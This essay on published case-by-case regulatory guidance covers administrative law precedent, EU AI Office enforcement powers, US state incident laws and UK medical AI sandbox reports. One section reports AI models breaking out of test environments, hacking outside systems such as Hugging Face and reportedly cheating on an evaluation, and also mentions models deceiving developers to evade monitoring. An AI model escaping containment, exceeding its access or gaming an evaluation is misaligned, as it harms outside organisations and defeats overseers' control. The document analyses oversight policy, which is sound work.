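# Published case-by-case regulatory guidance as a way to build shared AI safety norms

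## Rules, decisions and guidance as ways to set a norm

A regulator that publishes case-by-case guidance examines one firm's conduct, works out what the law requires of that firm, and makes its reasoning public so that other firms can act on it. Regulators of securities, medicines and personal data have long worked this way. AI regulators are newer, and the companies they oversee have not yet agreed on what counts as careful safety practice.

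In a hypothetical case, a regulator reviews how one frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) tests a new model for dangerous abilities. The developer asked the model to help design a pathogen, and recorded a low risk because the model refused. But the refusal came from safety training, which someone who stole the model could remove, so the test didn't show whether the model was able to help. The regulator can make this developer repeat the work. It suspects that other developers test in the same way, and must decide what to tell them and in what form.

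American lawyers have argued about that choice since the 1940s, and they sort the options into rulemaking, adjudication and guidance.

### The three instruments

Rulemaking means making a general, binding rule for the future. In the United States, an agency usually does this through notice and comment, a procedure laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reads and responds to the comments, then publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after that.

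Those minimums add up to two months, but the work takes much longer. A White House office also reviews significant rules, once as proposals and again in final form, and the agency must show that the benefits of an economically significant rule justify its costs. A valid rule then binds everyone it covers, as well as the courts, much as a statute would. The agency must repeat the procedure to amend or repeal the rule. It can skip notice and comment where they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In the made-up case, a rule might require every developer to test a version of its model that no longer refuses, and every developer could object before the requirement became law.

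Adjudication means deciding what the law requires of a particular party on particular facts. The result is an "order", which the Act defines as a final disposition "other than rulemaking but including licensing" (quoted in Open Casebook's *Adjudication*, a chapter of a law-school textbook). That definition covers both the outcome of a contested hearing and a refusal to let a product onto the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* recounts that Congress modeled agency hearings on the adversarial process used in courts. The participants are therefore the opposing sides and someone to judge between them, and competitors are usually absent.

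An order primarily affects the party it names. It affects other firms when it serves as precedent, meaning that later decision-makers must follow it or explain why they depart from it. Not every order is precedential. Some agencies treat all their appellate decisions as precedential and others only some, according to *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

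Guidance is a regulator's statement of how it reads the law or will use its discretion, and it does not formally bind anyone. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, a 2019 study by the Yale law professor Parrillo based on interviews with 135 people in government, industry and NGOs, lists some of its names, including circulars, bulletins, interpretive letters, enforcement manuals and FAQs. Nobody has a full count, but estimates for particular agencies put its volume at 20, 40 or even 200 times the page count of their regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance from notice and comment, so an agency can issue and change it quickly. The usual justification is that a firm may propose another way of meeting the law and the agency must consider it fairly, though Parrillo found that many firms feel they have no real choice but to comply. Lawyers agree that statements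 of policy should not bind, but many court decisions let an agency hold as firmly to its published interpretation of a statute as to a rule.

| | Rulemaking | Adjudication | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who wants to comment | The agency and the party | Whomever the agency chooses to consult |
| Whom it binds | Everyone the rule covers | The party; others only through precedent | Nobody, formally |
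| How long it takes | Months at best, sometimes years | As long as the case takes | As long as the drafting takes |
| How it changes | A new round of notice and comment | A later decision that gives reasons | A new document |

### *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency may announce a new standard while deciding a case, without first making a rule. The Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, was reorganising under a 1935 statute and needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its plan. While successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought its preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers had hidden nothing, and no statute, regulation or court decision forbade the purchases.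 The SEC still refused to let the managers convert the shares and required them to surrender the stock for what they had paid, plus interest.

The Court had already rejected that order once, in 1943, because the SEC had based it on a duty that it mistakenly believed courts imposed on company managers. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result for different reasons. It said its experience with reorganisations showed that managers control the accounts, the dividends and the reorganisation plan, and that managers who are also buying stock have a motive to keep the price low. The 1935 statute required the SEC to refuse plans that harmed investors. The Court upheld the order on those grounds.

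Justice Frank Murphy's opinion left the choice between a general rule and an individual order mainly to the agency's "informed discretion". Murphy preferred that an agency fill the gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible", because an agency can make law for the future and a court cannot. But he thought strictly requiring rules would cripple the agency. Nobody may have been able to reasonably foresee a problem, or the agency may have seen too little of it to turn a tentative judgment into a "hard and fast rule". The problem may also vary too much from case to case for any general wording to capture it. Murphy pointed out that every first decision of its kind applies a new standard to old conduct, and he told courts to weigh the unfairness of this against the harm of letting a result stand that defeats the statute.

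Justice Robert Jackson's dissent is the part most relevant to publication. Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". His more lasting complaint was that the SEC had expressly declined to state a general rule. In a note to its order, the SEC had warned that the same remedy might be wrong in other cases, for instance where managers had bought a few shares incidentally. A manager at another utility could read the decision and still not know which purchases were safe. Jackson wrote that the SEC's reasons for deciding the next case "remain locked in its own breast". His criticism is fair, and it applies to any regulator that publishes a single case, because readers can't use the reasons as a norm until they can tell how far those reasons extend.

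*Chenery* is still the law. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) repeated that agencies may generally develop standards by rule or by order unless Congress has specified otherwise, though it did not decide whether the tobacco statute in that case required a rule. The case involved all three instruments. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on what e-cigarette makers should put in their applications for approval, and it proposed a rule on the same subject that year. A court set a deadline of September 2020 for the applications, and more than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products. The FDA began refusing applications in August 2021 but did not issue its final rule until that October.

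Two makers of flavoured liquids argued that the FDA, in refusing their applications, had demanded stronger evidence than its guidance had led them to expect, including evidence that their flavours had benefits over tobacco-flavoured products. The Court unanimously sided with the FDA on that point. It acknowledged that firms "may have come away with the impression" of a less demanding standard, but found that the FDA had not changed its position. If it had, the FDA would have needed to acknowledge the change, give reasons for it, and take account of firms that had seriously relied on the old policy. The FDA had also urged applicants to submit marketing plans and then declined to evaluate them. The Court sent that issue back to the lower court to decide whether the error was harmless.

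People who practise in the field already knew this. Erika Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) that the FDA has always worked out its standards as applications come in, and that companies should not expect the agency to hold them to what guidance says. Lietzan also thinks this practice damages the rule of law, because firms must piece the rules together from whatever they can learn about individual decisions. Better publication of those decisions would address some of that complaint, but not the part about making policy as applications come in.

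American agencies are allowed to make policy through adjudication, and they once made a good deal of it that way, but over several decades they have largely moved to rulemaking, according to Phillips (2021), who argues in *A Change of Policy* for reviving the older method. The legal scholar Stack thinks the doctrine that agencies do not have to justify their choice of instrument is hard to reconcile with the rule of law.

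Frontier AI looks like the sort of field Murphy had in mind. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers begin mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and probably move towards specific rules over time. Their reasons are similar to Murphy's: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still young. They add that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practice is adequate than to write detailed rules. They address how specific requirements should be, not how regulators announce them. Still, an engineer can learn very little from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" until somebody applies it to a real test, and that application is a case. Schuett and colleagues also concede that a more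 rule-heavy approach might be better if developers cannot cope with regulatory uncertainty.

One of Murphy's reasons counts against using published cases to build shared norms. If safety problems differ so much between developers that no rule could capture them, developers will not learn much from a decision about another developer. Publishing cases makes most sense for a problem that keeps coming up but that the regulator understands too poorly to write a rule for.

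### What counts as a published case

A supervised case is one developer's system, incident or practice that a regulator examines individually; the European Commission's AI Office, for example, has powers to do this under the EU AI Act. A published case is a public account of a supervised case that gives the regulator's reasons as well as the outcome. A press release that announces a fine and stops there does not qualify. The main forms, from most to least formal, are these:

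- A reasoned decision resolves a matter by setting out the facts, the law and the steps between them, and it may carry the status of precedent.
- A consent order is a settlement that the agency makes enforceable against the firm that signed it, usually without a finding of liability.
- A no-action or advisory letter tells one firm, on the facts it has described, that staff do not plan to recommend enforcement or how they read the law.
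- An exit report closes a project in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product for a limited time under supervision, and records what the participants did, found and learned.
- An anonymised digest draws lessons from one or more cases and leaves out the firms' names.

Some of these documents, especially consent orders, give little reasoning, so they don't meet the definition whatever their legal weight. Formality is also a poor guide to usefulness. In the hypothetical case, a formal decision might spend most of its pages on whether the developer broke the law, while a two-page digest could describe the faulty test and a better one, which an engineer at another company would probably prefer.

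Published cases can fall under more than one of the three instruments. A reasoned decision comes from adjudication, while an advisory letter or a digest works as guidance. The distinction was never very sharp. ACUS notes that agencies also use precedential decisions to communicate how they interpret the law or intend to use their discretion.

### The claimed benefit and the objections to it

The argument for publishing is mostly that one review can help many developers. To find the flaw in the made-up case, the regulator needed confidential test records and staff who could understand them. It does this work once, and writing up the result costs comparatively little. Other developers can then read the account and fix their own tests without going through a review. This is a spillover, meaning a change that a case causes in the conduct of firms that were not party to it. A rule would reach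 the same firms, and how its cost compares depends on how often the problem recurs. But the regulator would have to know the right general answer before writing a rule, whereas to publish a case it needs to know only what was wrong with one test. Publishing saves effort only if other developers share the flaw, recognise it from the description, and have some reason to act.

Administrative lawyers have raised three main objections to making norms this way. One concerns legitimacy, because a norm may come to govern people who had no say in it, or may come from a body with no authority to make it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws from administrative law the lesson that giving reasons and letting the public take part both help to make official power legitimate. A published case gives reasons, but people outside the case can seldom take part.

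The worry about consistency is that a regulator will treat like cases differently. For example, two developers might run the same faulty test, and one gets a formal order while the other gets a friendly letter, perhaps because different staff handled the files or one company had better lawyers. Stack lists coherence as one of five requirements the rule of law places on government, along with authorization, notice, justification and procedural fairness.

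A body of norms ossifies, or hardens, when making or changing norms takes too much time or effort. Rules can harden because each amendment needs another round of notice and comment. Published cases can harden too. If five companies rebuild their testing around one decision and the regulator later learns that the decision was mistaken, it has to explain the mistake to all five companies.

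## Which AI cases reach a regulator

In the made-up case, the developer recorded a low risk and carried on. The flawed test hurt nobody, so no victim complained and no newspaper asked questions. A regulator would have found the flaw only by asking for the test records. Readers can learn from published cases only what somebody has examined, and as of December 2026 outsiders can examine frontier developers in several quite different ways.

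| Route | What the outsider sees | Can the firm decline? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office request for information | Documents and written answers | Only at the risk of a fine |
| AI Office evaluation | The model itself, possibly including its weights | Only at the risk of a fine |
| State incident report | The firm's own short account | No, but the firm first decides whether the incident qualifies |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An independent auditor's review | No |
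| Federal Trade Commission subpoena | Documents and testimony | It can object, but it can't simply refuse |
| Evaluator embedded in the firm | Much of what employees see | Yes |
| Regulatory sandbox | The project that the firm brings | Yes, because firms apply to join |

### The European Union

The AI Office has the widest powers, but until August 2026 it depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to show the EU and which office to show it to. In May, OpenAI was reportedly offering the European Commission access to a new model that can find and exploit gaps in cyber defences, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency instead, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European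 Commission's AI Office*.

That changed on 2 August, when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The Office can require documents and information. If those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to fix a problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also be fined for ignoring a request, answering misleadingly or refusing access.

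The Commission sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. The requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Companies whose models may pose systemic risks got extra questions about their additional duties. Some developers got no request. Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said this was because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

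An evaluation can go much deeper than a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators use the programming interface that customers use, and also access the source code, the servers that run the model, and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. They may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that employees have, if it suits the evaluation's purpose. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission must examine the ties to developers of any outside experts it brings in, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

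These powers would be enough to redo the test in the made-up case. With the weights, evaluators could train the refusals out of the model and ask it about pathogens again.

The AI Office has few people for such work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites slightly different figures from a Commission official: 38 people on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole Office. Reports also conflict on whether the Office has gained more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 additional staff as part of the August launch, but Soares writes that the Commission has only proposed those posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027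 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably right.

### The Hugging Face breach as a supervised case

An accident provided the first real test of these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests supposed to keep them away from real systems.

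OpenAI and Anthropic both told EU officials about the incidents (Jurist, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*, 2026). By 31 July the Commission was in talks with them (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). On 9 October the Office's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on models that escape control, according to the European Commission.

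*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Other developers would most like to see the answers about changed practices, since they could learn how two companies responded to a similar problem.

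As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is unclear whether the Commission can win such a case. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Stanciuc also cites people familiar with the matter who disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

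If the Commission's decision focuses on whether the Act covers testing, other developers will learn about the Commission's jurisdiction but not much about how to contain a model. If the Commission loses on that point, it may also not find out about later failures of the same kind, because testing is when a developer tries hardest to find out what a new model can do.

### The United States

American authorities learn about frontier developers mainly through state reporting requirements. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

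California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report is short and gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

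The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers the following:

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or stealing them, with death or injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage from a single incident
- a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury
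- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law. This is because nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the item on deception comes close, and a company could dispute whether it applied. So OpenAI's home state did not require anyone to report the year's best-known AI safety failure.

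Senate Bill 53 does require some disclosure when nothing has gone wrong. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The developer in the made-up case would have complied by publishing its "low" result, and the summary wouldn't necessarily have revealed that the model had only refused to answer. From 1 January 2027, the state will give its legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

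New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls this the first such state requirement. An audit might well find the flawed test, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong.

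The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can obtain more of a company's internal records. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. Its investigators will want to know whether a company misled its customers about safety, and a company that ran a bad test may have described it honestly.

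The people who currently see the most inside AI companies may be independent evaluators rather than regulators. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI (2026) followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Bank examiners have more power than these evaluators, because a bank can't send them away and their agency can order it to change. METR can write a critical report, subject to some redactions, but it can't order changes. A regulator could still use its findings as good material for a published case.

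### Cases that never arrive

None of these routes picks cases at random, so the cases a regulator sees differ systematically from the ones it doesn't (selection bias).

Companies that volunteer for scrutiny are likely to look better than average. A company that applies to a sandbox probably has a legal question and a product it's fairly confident in, and it's unlikely to bring a system it suspects is unsafe. The same goes for developers that let evaluators test their systems. A regulator that learned only from volunteers might conclude that the industry's practices are sound and that its main problem is unclear law.

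Scandals have the opposite effect. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Suppose that agents escape from test environments 100 times in a year, that developers notice 40 of those escapes, and that 5 do visible harm to somebody else. A regulator that starts its inquiries from scandals would see only those 5, and might conclude that escaped agents usually attack other companies, when 95 of the 100 did not. It might learn just as much from the other 35 that developers noticed, with far less harm. Nobody can write up the 60 that went unnoticed, and that number will grow if frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

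Disclosure also biases which cases reach a regulator. OpenAI has pointed out that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, so what becomes public depends largely on each company's own policy. Both companies that the Commission is questioning had disclosed their incidents publicly. A developer that tested its agents less, or disclosed less, would have given the Commission less to ask about. The company with the most cases may simply be the one that looks hardest for problems, so case counts are a bad way to compare companies' safety.

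The European Commission has opened some reporting channels that don't rely on the developer. According to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), employees can report suspected violations confidentially, and so can businesses that build products on someone else's model. These channels should help with failures that a company hides, but they won't do much about failures that nobody at the company has noticed, such as a flawed test that everyone there trusts.

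### Schauer's argument about vivid cases

Even a case that the regulator understands thoroughly can mislead it about other cases. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, made this argument about courts in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). Common-law judges who settle a dispute also make law for later ones. A good rule has to suit all the situations it will govern, but the judge has only one of them in view, with real people and memorable facts. Psychologists have found that people estimate how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so a judge is inclined to treat the case at hand as typical and write a rule that fits the others badly. Schauer worried that this can happen in ordinary cases as well as in the hard cases that lawyers have long said make bad law.

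Defenders of the common law answer that judges deciding a concrete case see consequences they'd never think of in the abstract. That's true, but it helps them make a better rule only if the case resembles the other cases the rule will cover.

The Hugging Face breach has the features Schauer worried about. It is dramatic, it has a named victim, and a very similar incident at Anthropic followed within days. The obvious lesson, to seal test environments off from the internet, is probably good advice for testing, but it does nothing about an agent that already has legitimate access to a company's systems for its daily work. A regulator that had just spent six months on escapes from test environments might not think to ask about such agents.

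The usual reply to Schauer is that people who write general rules do the same thing, as California recently did. In September 2026, amid alarm over the rogue-agent incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same summer's accidents prompted both the European inquiries and the Californian rules.

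The reply shows that vivid incidents can influence rulemaking too, but not that they influence it as much as case-by-case decisions. Newsom's order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Because some of that content predated the incidents, they seem to have had more effect on whether California acted than on what it wrote. Notice and comment also brings in companies in different situations, whereas a regulator deciding one case has to look for those situations itself.

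However, a decision about one company can stay narrow. If the regulator describes the test environment, the flaw and the fix, and acknowledges that it hasn't looked at agents in everyday use, readers can tell how widely the lesson applies. Schauer's argument is strongest when the regulator or its readers derive a general norm from one case.

### Getting a better sample

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which is probably too few for incidents to show a pattern. The two escapes from the summer of 2026 are similar enough to compare, since both happened in testing and both reached outside systems. But a regulator can't learn from two cases which safeguards generally work, and can't learn anything from these two about how to test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

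Tests are the right thing to count, not companies, because each developer runs many tests on each model and a regulator could treat every test as a possible case. There are few enough companies to include every one, so the regulator doesn't need to sample them.

Random selection would then work within each company. Say a developer runs 200 safety tests a year and 20 of them have the flaw in the made-up case. A regulator that examined 15 tests at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one flawed test. If examining each test took one evaluator two weeks, covering five developers would take about 150 weeks, roughly a tenth of what a 36-person unit can do in a year. That seems manageable. The law is a bigger obstacle, at least in Europe. As Christoph describes the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model when it lacks enough information or its advisers raise an alarm, so a random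 evaluation might lack a legal basis. Requesting the records of randomly chosen tests would be easier to defend.

Putting one question to every firm takes fewer resources. The August requests came close to this, and Christoph had recommended something similar before the powers took effect, partly because it would expose gaps before they become accepted practice. If the AI Office asked every frontier developer whether it tests a version of its model that no longer refuses requests, it would learn whether the flaw was one company's mistake or standard practice. This would work only if the office included the developers it already talks to, whom it partly left out in August.

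The weakness is that companies write their own answers. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders criticising the Act because its most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The two methods therefore work best together, with all developers asked the same question and some of their answers checked at random.

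Neither will bring in many near misses, such as an escape that a developer stopped in time. To learn about those, a regulator has to go looking for failures. It could lower the threshold for incident reports so that an escape counts even when nobody gets hurt, which would have covered the Hugging Face breach in California. It could also ask every developer for its worst containment failure of the past year, so that having one to report is normal. Developers will be more willing to answer if a candid reply doesn't automatically lead to a fine. But a regulator can't promise that for every failure, and it would most want to punish the worst ones.

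## How a confidential case becomes a published one

What a regulator learns about a developer first goes into a confidential file. To turn that file into guidance other developers can use, the regulator has to establish the facts, write down its reasons, hear the developer's claims that parts are secret, redact what it agrees is secret, approve the text and release it. Someone can stop or shorten the account at nearly every step, and who can do so depends on how the case reached the regulator.

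### Decisions by the European Commission

A model provider under investigation has little control over the fact-finding, though any outside experts the Commission appoints must keep what they see confidential. The Commission collects the facts it needs to prove a breach, so its account can leave out things an engineer at another company may want to know, because no lawyer thought to ask about them.

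The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs most of this process. Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. Competitors have no such right, even if the case sets a standard they will later have to meet. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them with a formal decision. That decision could be as useful to other developers as one imposing a fine, because it would show them a practice that the Commission had examined and let stand.

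The Commission can then require the provider to mark what it considers secret, both in its own documents and in the Commission's decision. It can also require the provider to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the provider doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the provider, which has one week to object. The Commission can answer an objection with a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least another week away, which gives the provider some time to go to court.

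The regulation does not require publication of the final decision. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, doesn't seem to require it for these cases either. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, has the Commission inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not mention informing the public. Article 52 requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but such a list does not explain the reasons for a decision.

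The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is stricter. Article 80 requires the Commission to publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, non-compliance and fines. Each published decision must name the parties and give the main content, with due regard for confidential information.

The Commission can choose to publish its AI Act decisions. It presumably expects to, since it asks providers to mark secrets in them and would have little reason to if the decisions stayed confidential. It will almost certainly announce any large fine. It is least likely to publish decisions that close a case without a fine or accept a provider's promise to change, though these may describe good practice better than decisions that impose fines.

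### Exit reports from European sandboxes

In a sandbox, the provider can block publication. Article 57 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires the authority to write an exit report on each project. Under paragraph 8, the report "may be made publicly available" only if both the provider and the national authority explicitly agree. The word "may" means that even their agreement doesn't oblige anyone to publish. The Commission and the AI Board also need the provider's agreement to read the report.

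The firm has little to gain by agreeing to publication, because authorities that later check the product must take the exit report "positively into account" whether or not it is public. A firm with a favorable report might want the publicity, which would make the published reports more favorable than the unpublished ones.

Paragraph 16 requires some publication that firms cannot veto, though confidentiality rules still apply. National authorities must report every year on their sandboxes, including best practices, incidents and lessons learnt, and must put the reports or abstracts of them online. But the first report is due only a year after a sandbox opens. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to give member states until 2 August 2027 to get a sandbox running, a year later than before. A country that waits until the deadline may publish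 nothing until August 2028.

The European Commission must also make common rules for sandboxes, including for exit reports, according to its *Article 58* page. It published a draft in December 2025, and the EDPS (2026), the EU's own data protection supervisor, commented on it in March. The Commission adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law.

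Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, call for "wide dissemination of the outcomes" and encourage authorities to publish exit reports in a language that many foreign providers understand. They also warn that leaving a sandbox doesn't mean the product has been approved. However, the veto remains, because an implementing regulation can't override the Act it implements.

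*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, promises that learning outcomes will reach "all AI innovators". The annual reports might achieve that, but the exit reports will do so only where firms cooperate. Authorities can also publish general lessons from a pilot. *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor* (2026) is the final report on a pilot run by a German state ministry, the Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, with two federal authorities. Spain has produced compliance guides from its own pilot.

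### The AI Airlock

The UK's medicines regulator has published more about its AI sandbox cases than most. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for AI products that count as medical devices. About 40 developers applied for the pilot, which ended in March 2025. The agency chose five, one of which became insolvent. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the other four:

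- Philips used a language model to write synthetic radiology reports, and used a model again to judge the quality of summaries. The MHRA warned that a model judging another model's work may reinforce its errors instead of catching them.
- AutoMedica tested a tool that answers medical questions by looking them up in national clinical guidelines. It invented nothing in 436 answers, while a baseline model did so 23 times.
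- OncoFlow, which matches cancer patients to treatments, tried out ways of explaining its suggestions. Of 16 clinicians surveyed, 75% called understanding the AI's reasoning extremely important.
- Newton's Tree monitored how often hospital staff agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed about the same in Leeds.

The Newton's Tree result may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without thinking. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Three of the four in Leeds had over ten years' experience and worked office hours. The MHRA notes that one reader could account for the trend, so other hospitals should treat it as a reason to monitor their own staff, not as an established effect.

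The second phase accepted seven products from 51 applications. TORTUS and Numan looked at when a product goes beyond its stated purpose. Panakeia and Octopath studied how to measure the performance of AI that reads tissue slides. NHS England, Eye2Gene and DeepX worked on monitoring products and updating them safely.

TORTUS makes software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. It tested two safeguards, one that removes invented content and one that blocks instructions to do things outside the product's purpose. The second worked well when testers attacked it but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't attacking it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that a test full of deliberate attacks may miss the problems that come up in ordinary work, a lesson that any developer could use.

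Octopath raised a different problem because its software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing, but a test that treats the pathologists' count as correct would count these as errors.

The firms wrote the second-phase case reports themselves. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects them, explains that the agency helped frame the questions and advised on the tests, while the firms did all the testing and analysis. In the pilot, the agency did not review the firms' technical files or see the datasets they used.

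What readers learn from a published case can depend on who writes it. In the summary of its own report, TORTUS writes that its main safeguard cut out-of-scope content in real consultations from 2.9% of text chunks to 1.3%. In its report, the MHRA counts whole notes instead, and the share with possible out-of-scope content fell from about 39% to 20%. These figures are compatible if a note has about 17 chunks and the problem occurs independently in each, since 2.9% of chunks would then mean 39% of notes, and 1.3% would mean 20%. But a doctor signs a whole note, and a competitor who read only TORTUS's summary might not realize that, without the safeguard, about two notes in five could have the problem.

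Every Airlock report comes with a disclaimer. The MHRA published the pilot report with a notice saying the report "does not constitute formal MHRA guidance". It repeated this for phase two and added that the firms' case reports are not its policy either. Philips included its own disclaimer, partly in capitals, saying that the results imply no defect in its product and no new requirements for the company.

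These disclaimers are accurate, because the reports leave the main legal questions open. One aim of the TORTUS project was to determine when note-taking software influences clinical decisions enough to belong in a higher risk class. The MHRA concluded that this needs further clarification. A rival can copy TORTUS's test design but still won't know its own product's risk class. The firms' reports don't count as published cases, because they don't give the regulator's reasons. The programme reports come closer, though many of their recommendations are for guidance that the MHRA has yet to write.

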